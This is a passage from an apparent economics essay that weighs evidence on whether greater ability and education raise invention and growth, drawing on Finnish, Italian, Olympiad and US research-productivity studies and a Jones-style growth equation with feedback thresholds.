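Another answer is that the comparison used the wrong quantity. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the speed at which a country catches up depends on its level of education, not on how fast that level is rising. Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel tested both measures in 1994 and found, according to Cinnirella and Streb, that the level of schooling predicted growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined labour and capital, a rough measure of technology), but increases in schooling did not.

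Ludger Woessmann, who also worked on the Prussian study, and Eric Hanushek examined the possibility that pupils had learned little. They measured education by scores on international mathematics and science tests instead of years in school, using data from about fifty countries between 1960 and 2000. Countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, enough to more than double their relative income over forty years. Once the calculation included test scores, years of schooling did almost nothing to predict growth.

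If they are right, Pritchett's result is only weak evidence against the idea that greater ability leads to more discovery. Where children sat in classrooms without learning, their ability did not rise, so we cannot infer from slow growth there what abler people would have achieved.

But growth may also raise test scores. A country that is getting richer can pay for better teachers, and parents who expect good jobs for their children have reason to push them harder at school. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow argued in 2000 that most studies of schooling and growth had shown only a correlation. Students also took many of the tests late in the period, after much of the growth that the scores are supposed to explain.

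Fifty countries is a small sample too, and neighbouring countries aren't independent cases. Several East Asian economies combined very high scores with very fast growth, but they also saved heavily and built up export industries. A few such countries can produce a strong correlation between scores and growth, whichever of these shared features caused the growth. Historical comparisons are weaker still. One study of growth between 1870 and 1914 found only minor effects of school enrolment, but it covered just seven countries.

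### Average skill and exceptional skill

Ordinary schooling might help countries to copy technology, with exceptional people needed only to extend it. Jérôme Vandenbussche, Philippe Aghion and Costas Meghir proposed a theory much like this in 2006, in which basic education matters for imitation and higher education for innovation.

Elite skills seem to matter even when a country is copying technology, and mass literacy seems to matter for invention too. Copying a steam engine takes someone who can choose the right size and make it work. The French elite seems to have mattered even though France was mostly copying at first, with the help of industrial spies, smuggled machines and more than 10,000 English artisans. Hanushek and Woessmann also found that high-level skills were associated with faster growth particularly in countries that lagged behind. Invention also depends on more than inventors,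 since a research laboratory needs many literate people who don't invent anything themselves. In Prussia, mass literacy was associated with patents in the most advanced industries.

Most of these results concern catching up. The main exception is the Prussian patents, where the direction of causality is unknown. French towns with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* also showed more innovations per head at the 1851 London exhibition. None of the historical studies measured ability directly. A man who could sign his name had been taught to write, and a subscriber had money and an interest in science, but neither was necessarily cleverer than his neighbours.

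Spreading literacy also stops adding to growth once everyone can read. With 84 per cent of Prussians already literate, teaching the rest to read would have raised manufacturing employment by at most about 2 percentage points, even on the estimates of Becker and colleagues. Further gains would have had to come from teaching people more, and Prussian secondary schools were not positively linked to factory employment or patents. This may be partly because pupils at the Gymnasium, the most popular type, spent sixteen of their thirty weekly hours on Latin and Greek.

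## From ability and education to inventions in Finland and Italy

Comparisons between counties can't show whether the Prussians who learned to read were the ones who took out patents. Finland and Italy keep records on individuals, which economists have used to match inventors to their schooling, their parents and, in Finland, their test scores. This lets them examine the second link, from greater ability to more discovery, in individuals.

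### Test scores and parents in Finland

Finnish men, like Norwegian and Dutch ones, take an intelligence test for the armed forces. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen, matched men's scores to patents and to their parents' incomes. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors. Part of this effect came from high scorers getting more education, but a direct effect remained. The effect also held between brothers close in age, who share parents and usually schools, so a favourable home can't be the whole explanation. A high score made more difference to becoming an inventor than to becoming a doctor or a lawyer.

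*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) describes the Finnish correlation between invention and visuospatial IQ (reasoning about shapes) as significant but relatively weak. However, a weak correlation is almost inevitable when the outcome is rare, so it is poor evidence of how steeply the chance of inventing rises with IQ. Suppose that one man in 100 becomes an inventor and that every 15 points of IQ doubles his chance. A man with an IQ of 130 is then four times as likely to become an inventor as a man with an IQ of 100, and sixteen times as likely as a man with an IQ of 70. Yet the correlation between IQ and being an inventor is only about 0.07, because about 97 per cent of the men with an IQ of 130 never invent anything.

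Sons of richer parents were also more likely to invent, but this advantage shrank greatly, though it did not vanish, once the researchers allowed for the parents' education and the son's own score. A high score also raised a man's chances more if his father had a high income, which suggested to Aghion and his co-authors that Finland was wasting some of the talent of poorer families.

Parental income is a good predictor of who becomes an inventor, according to BFI's *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), a University of Chicago summary that compares Finland with the United States. This is surprising in Finland, which has low income inequality and high social mobility. In the full paper, Aghion, Akcigit and two colleagues (2023) returned to the puzzle with data on 1.45 million Finns and their parents, and attributed much of the pattern to parents' education. To separate the effect of education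 from that of inherited talent, they used the distance to the nearest university, which affected whether a parent took a master's degree. Parents who took the degree because they lived closer to a university were more likely to have children who became inventors.

Educating one generation therefore seems to have made the next more inventive, which is the kind of feedback an intelligence explosion would need. But the effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s. Educated parents may have been giving their children something that the old schools gave only to some students. If so, better schools can provide much of the same advantage.

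### Engineering degrees closer to home

Until 1959, anyone who wanted a university engineering degree in Finland had to go to Helsinki or to a small Swedish-speaking university in Turku. Oulu, more than 600 kilometres north of Helsinki, then began to offer the degree, followed by Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969. The number of new engineering students rose from 600 a year in 1960 to 1,800 a year less than 20 years later.

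Toivanen and Väänänen (2011), in *Education and Invention*, used this expansion to estimate how much an engineering degree adds to a person's chance of inventing something. They compared 2,328 Finns who had successfully applied for American patents between 1988 and 1996 with a random sample of the working-age population. A third of the inventors had a master's degree or doctorate in engineering, compared with about 2 per cent of the others. That alone doesn't show that the degree made them inventive, because inventive people may choose engineering.

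The researchers therefore measured how far each person's birthplace was from the nearest technical university open when that person turned 18. Being 100 kilometres closer raised the chance of taking an engineering degree by about a tenth. If distance affects patents only by affecting who takes a degree, any extra patents among people born nearby must come from the extra degrees.

On that assumption, a degree led to 0.23 to 0.30 additional patents over the nine years, or one patent for every three or four engineers. A simple comparison of engineers with other people gives only 0.11 or 0.12. If the most inventive people had been choosing engineering anyway, the simple comparison would have given the higher figure. Toivanen and Väänänen suggest that the new universities attracted unusually inventive people who would otherwise have done something else. The positive effect of the degree and the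 lower figure from the simple comparison both remain in the published version, Toivanen and Väänänen (2016).

Another possible explanation is that areas near technical universities also have more industries that produce patents. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate their estimate, and their regressions did not control for region. The higher figure is also very imprecise. It comes from a smaller sample in which they could adjust for the father's education, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.6.

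They also compared people who turned 18 before and after each university opened. The table shows their figures for the province around Oulu and for the Helsinki region, which had a technical university throughout. The figures count graduates of lower-level engineering colleges as engineers.

| Region | Turned 18 in | Became engineers | Became inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu | 1950–58 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
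| Oulu | 1960–68 | 2.2% | 0.19% |
| Helsinki | 1950–58 | 3.4% | 0.18% |
| Helsinki | 1960–68 | 5.7% | 0.28% |

Around Oulu, the share of engineers tripled and the share of inventors more than quadrupled, or about one additional inventor for every ten or eleven additional engineers. But the earlier group included only 10 inventors and the later one 59. The earlier group was also 48 to 56 years old when the patent records began, while the later group was 38 to 46, so age may explain some of the difference. And the share of engineers rose by even more percentage points around Helsinki, where the existing university was expanding. The figures are consistent with more engineers leading to more inventors, but they can't separate the effect of a new university from that of a national boom in engineering.

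Toivanen and Väänänen calculated how many patents Finland would have produced without the three new universities. They replaced everyone's distance to the nearest technical university with their distance to the one in Helsinki, and the predicted number of American patents fell by 13 to 20 per cent, depending on the form of the equation. That is a large effect for an education policy, but it is an increase in the level of invention, and the calculation includes no mechanism by which one increase would make the next larger. It also leaves out what the additional engineers would have done otherwise. The researchers note that some might have contributed more to the economy in another career, even with fewer patents.

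### When a degree leads out of the factory

In Italy, a degree in science or engineering made some people less likely to patent. Until 1960, only pupils from academic high schools could study these subjects at university, although industrial technical schools taught applied versions of them. A 1961 law opened degrees in engineering, mathematics and the sciences to graduates of the industrial schools, at first with a cap on numbers. When the cap ended in 1965, industrial-school graduates starting these degrees rose from 2.0 to 6.8 per cent of all high-school graduates in one year.

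*Scientific Education and Innovation* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2017) followed 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973, 869 of whom later patented at least one invention. It matched graduates of industrial high schools who took a science degree after the reform with similar graduates who had left school before it. It then compared this difference with changes among people from academic schools with the same kind of degree, to allow for trends that affected everyone.

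According to this early draft, taking a degree reduced the chance of patenting by 43 to 58 per cent for people who had scored in the top quarter of the school-leaving exam, but increased it for those with lower marks. The lost inventions may have been mostly minor, because the top group's chance of obtaining an American patent did not fall significantly, and American patents cost Italian inventors considerably more to apply for.

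The two economists found an explanation in social security records. Before the reform, the best industrial graduates usually became technicians in manufacturing firms. As Bianchi told Kellogg Insight (2017), "part of their job was to make their machines a little better," and firms patented the improvements. With a degree, many such graduates instead became self-employed engineers or public servants, who seldom patent anything. Engineers had to pass a national exam to practise independently, which may have put off weaker students. These students stayed in private firms but were now more likely to become managers, who patent often.

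Even after matching on school records, the graduates who went to university may have been the ones who wanted to escape the factory. If they were also less interested in machines, some of the fall in patenting would have happened without the degree. But the change in what people invented is harder to explain this way. Industrial graduates with a degree became more likely to patent in medicine, chemistry and information technology, as academic graduates already did, while those without a degree did not. In the published version, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020) report both this change and the movement of some higher achievers into work that doesn't produce patents. They also find that the degree helped people reach top positions in firms, where they were more involved in innovation.

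The Italian result shows how a degree can make people better at inventing and still reduce the number of inventions. Suppose 10 out of 100 able technicians would patent something without a degree. A degree raises the chance to 14 per cent for those who stay in industry, but half of the 100 leave for jobs in which nobody patents, so the remaining 50 produce 7 inventors. Anyone who multiplied the Finnish estimate by the number of new Italian graduates would have predicted a rise in inventions.

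The total for Italy may not have fallen either, because firms that lost a technician could hire another, who might also improve the machines. The study compares groups of people, so it doesn't count the patents of whoever took the vacant job. A self-employed engineer can also do useful work without patenting anything, such as designing safer bridges, though this work doesn't necessarily help the next generation of inventors.

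### Do the exceptionally able achieve more?

The military and school records cover ordinary people as well as gifted ones, but they provide little evidence about people with the highest scores. Chollet's essay claimed that exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional achievement. Strictly, nobody can test proportionality with IQ, because the scale has no true zero, but researchers can test whether people at the very top achieve more than people just below them. Howard's suggestion that intelligence stops mattering in science above an IQ of about 120 implies that they should not.

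The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a good test. Each country sends a team of up to six high-school pupils, who try to solve six difficult problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, whether or not they became mathematicians. This avoids a common weakness of books about genius, which start with famous people and look back at their childhoods.

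The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among people from the same country and year, each additional point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A score one standard deviation higher was therefore associated with about an 11 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, in a group where 22 per cent earned one. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones, whereas they should have predicted it least well if ability stopped mattering above some threshold.

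The gap was widest for the greatest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who had earned doctorates in mathematics with everyone else who earned one between 1990 and 2010. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Only roughly ten competitors, or 0.2 per cent, ever won one, so the true multiple could be much smaller or larger. But the medallists also published more, received more citations and were more often invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

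An Olympiad score reflects years of practice as well as innate ability, so it isn't equivalent to an IQ score. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much each contributes. The score also measures problem-solving in the field of the later achievement, so it should predict that achievement better than a general test would. A more recent paper by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang concludes that Olympiads can identify future innovators in science and technology more widely.

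The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, run by American psychologists, has followed a broader group since the early 1970s. It found its participants by giving the SAT admissions test to 12- and 13-year-olds. According to Medical Xpress (2007), David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared children who had scored in the low to mid 500s on a section of the test with groups that had scored progressively higher, up to more than 700. They found no "ability ceiling", the point above which many educators had believed that further differences in ability did not matter.

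In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), Lubinski, Benbow and Kell counted what two groups from the study had achieved about four decades after the testing. Together the participants had 681 patents, 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, and 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. Few random groups of Americans of that size could come close to these totals. However, the participants knew they had been identified as gifted, and many had educated parents, so ability alone can't explain their achievements.

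Chollet was right that most exceptionally able people have fairly ordinary careers. Even among Olympiad competitors, 78 per cent never took a doctorate in mathematics, and 97 per cent of the high scorers in the earlier example invented nothing. But these figures are compatible with achievement rising steeply with ability, and the evidence contradicts the idea that more ability makes no difference once a person is already very able.

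### Talent without an opportunity

Among Olympiad competitors with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from rich countries to earn a doctorate in mathematics. They also produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule looked for signs that these competitors had moved into other academic fields or visible jobs in industry and found none. Plausible reasons for the gap include weak universities at home and the need for an income. Pupils in poorer countries may also train harder for the Olympiad because it offers a way into university, in which case an equal score would reflect less mathematical ability or less interest in research.

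If competitors from poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have had about 10 per cent more publications and 17 per cent more citations. These figures cover only people who reached the Olympiad, and many more never got that far. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but supplied 64 per cent of the gold medallists. If every country matched the rich countries' rate per head, the world would have more than four times as many young people of that standard. This overstates the lost talent, because each country can send only six people whatever its population, which favours small rich countries. Even so, a great deal of talent must go undiscovered.

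The same happens within rich countries. Agarwal and Gaule cite American research by Alex Bell and colleagues, which found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. Differences in ability that developed before the children started school may explain some of these gaps, but they can hardly explain a fivefold difference between two states.

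In Finland, women made up half of the comparison sample but only 8 per cent of the inventors. When Toivanen and Väänänen used distance to estimate the effect of an engineering degree, the remaining difference between men and women disappeared. This suggests that women patented less because so few had studied engineering.

Opening research to people who were previously shut out could therefore produce many more discoveries without anyone becoming cleverer. Wider access is also the easiest explanation to confuse with a gain in ability, because universities admitted more women, more poor students and more people from poor countries over the twentieth century while test scores were rising. A growing number of discoveries could reflect either or both.

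### From individual odds to national output

Suppose again that every 15 points of IQ doubles a person's chance of becoming an inventor, and that the twentieth century's score gains reflected ability as much as score differences within a generation do. At 0.3 points a year, the number of inventors would grow by about 1.4 per cent annually and quadruple in a century. That would contribute a lot to technology, but the growth rate would be constant. Even if a person's chance of inventing rises steeply with IQ, the growth rate would increase only if ability rose faster and faster.

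Even the quadrupling is too optimistic, because inventors compete for the same discoveries. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed designs for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, but without him someone else would probably have introduced the telephone soon afterward. A record that credits each invention to whoever finished first measures how much ability helps people win, but only part of each win benefits everyone else. If all the competitors became more able by the same amount, each would win as often as before, and the benefit would be somewhat earlier inventions. Similarly, some of the patents that Finland gained from its new universities might otherwise have gone to inventors elsewhere.

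This applies less to work that nobody else is close to doing. Agarwal and Gaule argue that other mathematicians can't easily replace what the missing Olympiad competitors would have produced, because the most talented are so much more likely to make breakthroughs. Their evidence supports the claim about talent better than the claim about replacement. Gold medallists are more likely to win a Fields Medal, but that doesn't show how long others would have taken to prove the same theorems.

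A shortage of research posts also limits the total. When the Soviet Union collapsed, talented Russian mathematicians moved to the United States, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that they displaced some American mathematicians. If the number of posts is fixed, raising everyone's ability doesn't add researchers, but it can make those who hold the posts better at their work. The medallists' lead over other people with doctorates suggests that it does. But comparisons between individuals also include the effect of ability on a person's chance of getting a post, and that chance can't rise for everyone if the number of posts is fixed.

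Other careers compete for the same people. In the follow-up of precocious American children, 2.3 per cent had become top executives and 2.4 per cent lawyers at major firms or organisations, together slightly more than the share who had earned tenure at a major research university. Lubinski and Benbow argued that a mathematically gifted person who leaves science makes "a contribution to society, not a loss of talent," according to Medical Xpress. Such work may benefit society, but it rarely adds to research. If abler people are worth more to banks and law firms as well as to laboratories, a general rise in ability needn't send a larger share of them into research. How many become researchers depends heavily on how many research posts governments and firms will pay for.

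## The American research workforce since the 1930s

In the United States, the number of research posts did grow, and enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared this growth with the pace of technical progress. (The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020.) The four economists treat the growth of technology as the product of two numbers:

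growth rate of technology = effective researchers × research productivity

If a million researchers keep technology growing at 2 per cent a year, and a generation later the same growth takes two million, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology by total factor productivity. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing national spending on "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. That spending is mostly on research and development but also covers software, books, music and films. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, so a laboratory's spending on equipment is counted as extra staff.

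By this measure, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year. Over the same period, total factor productivity growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. It fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s and eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 after the 1980s.

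Total factor productivity can change for reasons other than discovery, such as workers moving to jobs that suit them better. American firms also use foreign research, which this count omits. But foreign research was growing quickly too, so including it would not explain why productivity growth did not speed up.

The national figures could also mislead if firms add new products as the economy grows and each product has its own research team of constant size. Total research would then rise even if no team's work had become harder. To check this, Bloom and colleagues looked at individual technologies.

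### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues used the research budgets of about forty chip firms and equipment makers and found that each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in 1971. This figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of each firm's research counts as work on chips. Engineers had better software throughout, as Hanson pointed out in 2000, so progress per researcher fell despite better tools.

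The table shows some of the other cases. For crops, progress means percentage growth in harvest per acre. For drugs it means the number of new approvals, and for diseases the years of life saved. In the disease cases, research effort is the number of published clinical trials or of all publications.

| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
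| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Cotton yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 |

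Cotton is an exception, and cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Publication counts are a poor measure of effort, though, because scientists can publish more without doing more research.

Another objection is that researchers have goals besides the one measured. A gene that protects corn from insects may save the farmer money on pesticide without adding much to the harvest. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, accepts this point but doubts that the effect is large enough to explain the measured decline in research productivity. If productivity had stayed constant, the share of corn research devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent, and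 the share of chip research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100 per cent in 1970 to about 5 per cent. The lowest estimate of the decline for chips partly accounts for such shifts by weighting each firm's research budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, which fell from 75 to 8 per cent at Intel. That estimate still shows an eightfold decline.

Hand-picked cases may be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined firms listed on the stock market, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a sign of innovation. Research productivity fell by roughly 9 per cent a year on average. When they measured growth by sales and followed firms for three decades, research productivity fell in 88 per cent of the firms. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because a small firm that doubles its sales will find that hard to repeat once it is large,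 however good its ideas are. What's New Under the Sun reports similar declines among German firms and steeper ones among Chinese firms, but mixed results across Japanese manufacturing industries.

### Abler researchers and the wage adjustment

Years of schooling and test scores both rose during these decades, so researchers may have become more able. The count of effective researchers mostly leaves this out, because it divides research spending by the wage of people with degrees. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. A generation later, everyone with a degree is 30 per cent more able and earns 30 per cent more. The same 100 posts now cost $13 million, and dividing by the new wage of $130,000 still gives 100 effective researchers, although they can do the work of 130 from the earlier generation.

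The gain in ability shows up as higher research productivity, because each effective researcher achieves more. The measured 41-fold fall in productivity already includes any such gain, so it would understate how much harder discovery became. If researchers became 30 per cent more able between the 1930s and the 2000s, discovery became about 53 times harder, not 41. Nobody knows the right percentage, because IQ points don't convert into research output at a fixed rate.

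But the wage adjustment can also overstate the number of researchers, which exaggerates the decline in research productivity. As colleges expanded, they may have admitted less able students, which would have held down the average graduate's pay. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the wage series they divide by may therefore rise too slowly. When they repeated the calculations using income per person instead of graduates' earnings, the results were similar.

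Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure how much the average ability of researchers had changed. They estimate that the number of American researchers grew more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. If the most able candidates were already doing research in 1960, the newcomers would have lowered the average.

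Researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving research were weaker than average. Earnings also became more unequal among graduates as colleges grew, as one would expect if colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. From these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average researcher's ability fell by 49 per cent, in which case six times as many researchers would have only about three times as much research ability in total.

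Many other factors may have made earnings more unequal, so the direction of this change is more certain than its size. Ekerdt and Wu cite more direct evidence from Denmark, where Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially when the government expanded doctoral places after 2002.

The 49 per cent fall does not account for any general rise in ability, because the model assumes that the distribution of ability in the whole population never changed. The population's ability to do research would have had to nearly double to cancel the fall. Even without such a rise, discovery became harder after 1960, because researchers' combined ability tripled and growth did not speed up. But part of the decline in research productivity would be temporary, because researchers' average ability stops falling once their share of the workforce stops growing.

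### Where American growth came from

American incomes kept growing at about 2 per cent a year even though discovery appears to have become much harder. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) attributed most of the growth between 1950 and 1993 to increases in schooling and research. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) updated the calculation and added two more sources. The table gives each source's contribution in percentage points a year.

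| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–93 | Income per person since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Larger workforce, and so more researchers | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Larger share of the population in work | not included | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | not included | 0.3 |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 0 |
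| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The schooling figure is easy to reproduce. Between 1950 and 1993, the average American adult's schooling rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. Labour economists usually find that each year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 7 per cent, so four more years raise it by about 28 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent a year over the period.

The research figures are less certain. In the earlier calculation, Jones set the size of the effect of research so that the contributions would add up to the observed growth. He describes the later calculation as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. He also assumed that researchers' ability had not changed, reasoning that employers had always required a certain level of education. The schooling in the table therefore raises only the productivity of the general workforce. If researchers did become more able, the calculation counts their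 extra discoveries as an effect of their growing number.

Years of schooling and the share of workers who do research cannot rise for ever, because people cannot spend more than their whole lives at school and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Schooling has already nearly stopped rising. Since the 1990s, about 85 per cent of young Americans have finished high school and about a third have completed a four-year degree. Jones expects growth to slow a great deal once both increases end, because only the contribution from a growing workforce would remain.

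The slowdown may be far off, however. Fewer than one American worker in a hundred did research in 1993 by the official definition, which leaves plenty of room for that share to rise. Another source of growth may also take over. The economic historian Paul David showed that much of nineteenth-century growth came from a rising rate of investment in machines and buildings. When the investment rate stopped rising, growth did not slow, because schooling and research had begun to expand.

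Jones thinks abler researchers are unlikely to take the place of more researchers. If researchers always spend 20 years in education, that education makes them more productive by a fixed amount but doesn't make each generation better than the last. For ability to grow steadily while years of schooling stay constant, a child whose parents had learned twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour. Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

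### The growth equation

These ideas fit into a single equation, which is Jones's with the ability of researchers written separately from their number:

growth rate of A = θ × (Q × S)^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- S is the number of researchers.
- Q is their average ability, measured by how much research they can do. Doubling Q therefore has the same effect as doubling S. Unlike IQ, this scale has a true zero.
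- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. With λ = 1, twice the research input gives twice the growth. With λ = ¾, it gives only 68 per cent more, because some researchers make the same discoveries, as Bell and Gray did.
- β (beta) describes how quickly discovery gets harder as technology advances. With β = 0, it never does. With β = 3, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to an eighth unless research input rises.
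- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.

Bloom and colleagues' figures give an estimate of β, which measures how steeply research productivity falls as technology advances. American technology grew by about 1.5 per cent a year and so roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Since 3 to the power of 3.4 is about 42, β is about 3.4. The estimate is as high as 7.2 for corn yields but only 0.2 for chips. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips advanced so quickly, even though each advance made the next only slightly harder.

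The estimate assumes that λ = 1. If λ is ¾ instead, research productivity falls more slowly, which implies a β of about 2.6. The conclusions change little, because the long-run effects depend on β divided by λ, which stays near 3.5.

If λ = 1 and β = 3, the number of researchers must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing at 1 per cent. If better schools then make all researchers 30 per cent more able, once and for all, growth immediately jumps to 1.3 per cent. But faster progress makes the remaining discoveries harder sooner, so growth drifts back to 1 per cent.

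| Years after the gain in ability | Growth rate | Lead over technology without the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.12% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1.05% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 1.01% | 8.7% |
| Eventually | 1.00% | 9.1% |

The final lead is about 9 per cent, since the cube root of 1.3 is about 1.09. The gain in ability makes the country permanently richer but speeds up growth only for a time. The faster growth would be hard to spot in national statistics, since it never adds more than 0.3 percentage points a year.

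The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.2, as in chips, the same 30 per cent gain would eventually multiply the level of technology by 3.7, but technology would approach that level much more slowly. Jones calculates that if an economy is growing at 2 per cent and its long-run rate is 1 per cent, growth would take 14 years to fall to 1.5 per cent with β = 3, and 203 years with β = 0.2.

### When growth would accelerate

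So far ability has risen only once, from the outside. The simplest way to let discoveries raise it is to set Q = A^ψ, where ψ (psi) describes how strongly ability responds to technology. If ψ = 1, a doubling of technology doubles the ability of researchers. If ψ = 0, it does nothing for them. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(λψ − β)

With the number of researchers fixed, the last exponent determines how the growth rate changes. If λψ is less than β, the exponent is negative, and growth slows as technology advances. If they are equal, the growth rate is constant. If λψ exceeds β, each advance raises the growth rate, and growth in the equation accelerates without limit.

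The table shows what happens with λ = 1, β = 3 and an initial growth rate of 1 per cent.

| ψ | Growth after technology doubles | Growth after it doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% |

If researchers become twice as able each time technology doubles (ψ = 1), growth still falls by three-quarters. To reach the threshold, they would have to become eight times as able with each doubling.

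The equation also gives the feedback strength, which DanielLC asked about on LessWrong. A 1 per cent gain in ability eventually raises technology by λ/β per cent, which raises ability by a further λψ/β per cent. The feedback strength is therefore λψ/β, which is above one exactly when λψ exceeds β.

Weaker feedback still raises long-run growth when the number of researchers is growing. With 3 per cent more researchers a year and β = 3, long-run growth is 1 per cent if ψ = 0, 1.5 per cent if ψ = 1 and 3 per cent if ψ = 2. Growth is steady in all three cases, so steady growth doesn't rule out feedback through ability.

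The decline in research productivity is more informative. Because the number of researchers is calculated by dividing research spending by wages, general gains in ability don't raise that number and instead show up in research productivity. With λ = 1, the 3.4 estimated from the American figures is therefore β − ψ rather than β, and it measures how much faster discovery got harder than people got better at it. Acceleration requires this difference to be negative, which would have made research productivity rise, but productivity fell 41-fold.

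Ekerdt and Wu calculate that a simple count of researchers since 1960 gives a β of 1.8. Allowing for the fall in researchers' average ability as less able people were recruited makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, equivalent to a β of about 1. That is closer to the threshold but still positive, so abler minds and better tools together did not keep up with the rising difficulty of discovery. This test covers only the feedback that had time to operate, since a discovery that helps children takes decades to produce better researchers.

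### Steady percentages or steady steps

The economist Brad DeLong questioned whether any of this shows that discovery became harder. An early draft reported that the next doubling of chip density would take 25 times as many researchers as a doubling took in the early 1970s. In a note on that draft in *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) pointed out that chips had since become about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as one did in the early 1970s. He saw no reason to be surprised that it would need more researchers.

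What's New Under the Sun illustrates the problem using the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10 per cent a year when it has ten recipes, but by only 1 per cent when it has a hundred. The cooks are as inventive as ever, yet their research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by nine-tenths. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, suggesting that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

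"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in percentages to test standard models in which a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. In those models, researchers in a richer economy have better equipment and more knowledge to draw on, so the same number of them should produce larger absolute gains each year.

DeLong is right about chips. Between 1971 and 2014 they became about three million times as dense while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher was adding well over a hundred thousand times as many transistors per chip. But his objection doesn't hold for the economy as a whole, where technology only tripled and progress per researcher fell about 14-fold, even when measured in absolute steps instead of percentages. The medical cases don't depend on percentages either, because Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life directly.

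In the equation, a fixed group of researchers takes growing absolute steps if β is below 1, equal steps if it is 1, and shrinking steps if it is above 1. The estimate of about 1 from Ekerdt and Wu's correction would mean that a constant research force makes linear progress, much as Chollet described. Growth in the research force made the actual progress exponential.

### Harder to find, or harder to use?

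Slow growth may have causes other than a shortage of good ideas. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, which supports Chollet's claim that training takes longer as knowledge accumulates. But Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be spending more of their research budgets defending their markets, or that governments may be funding too little basic research.

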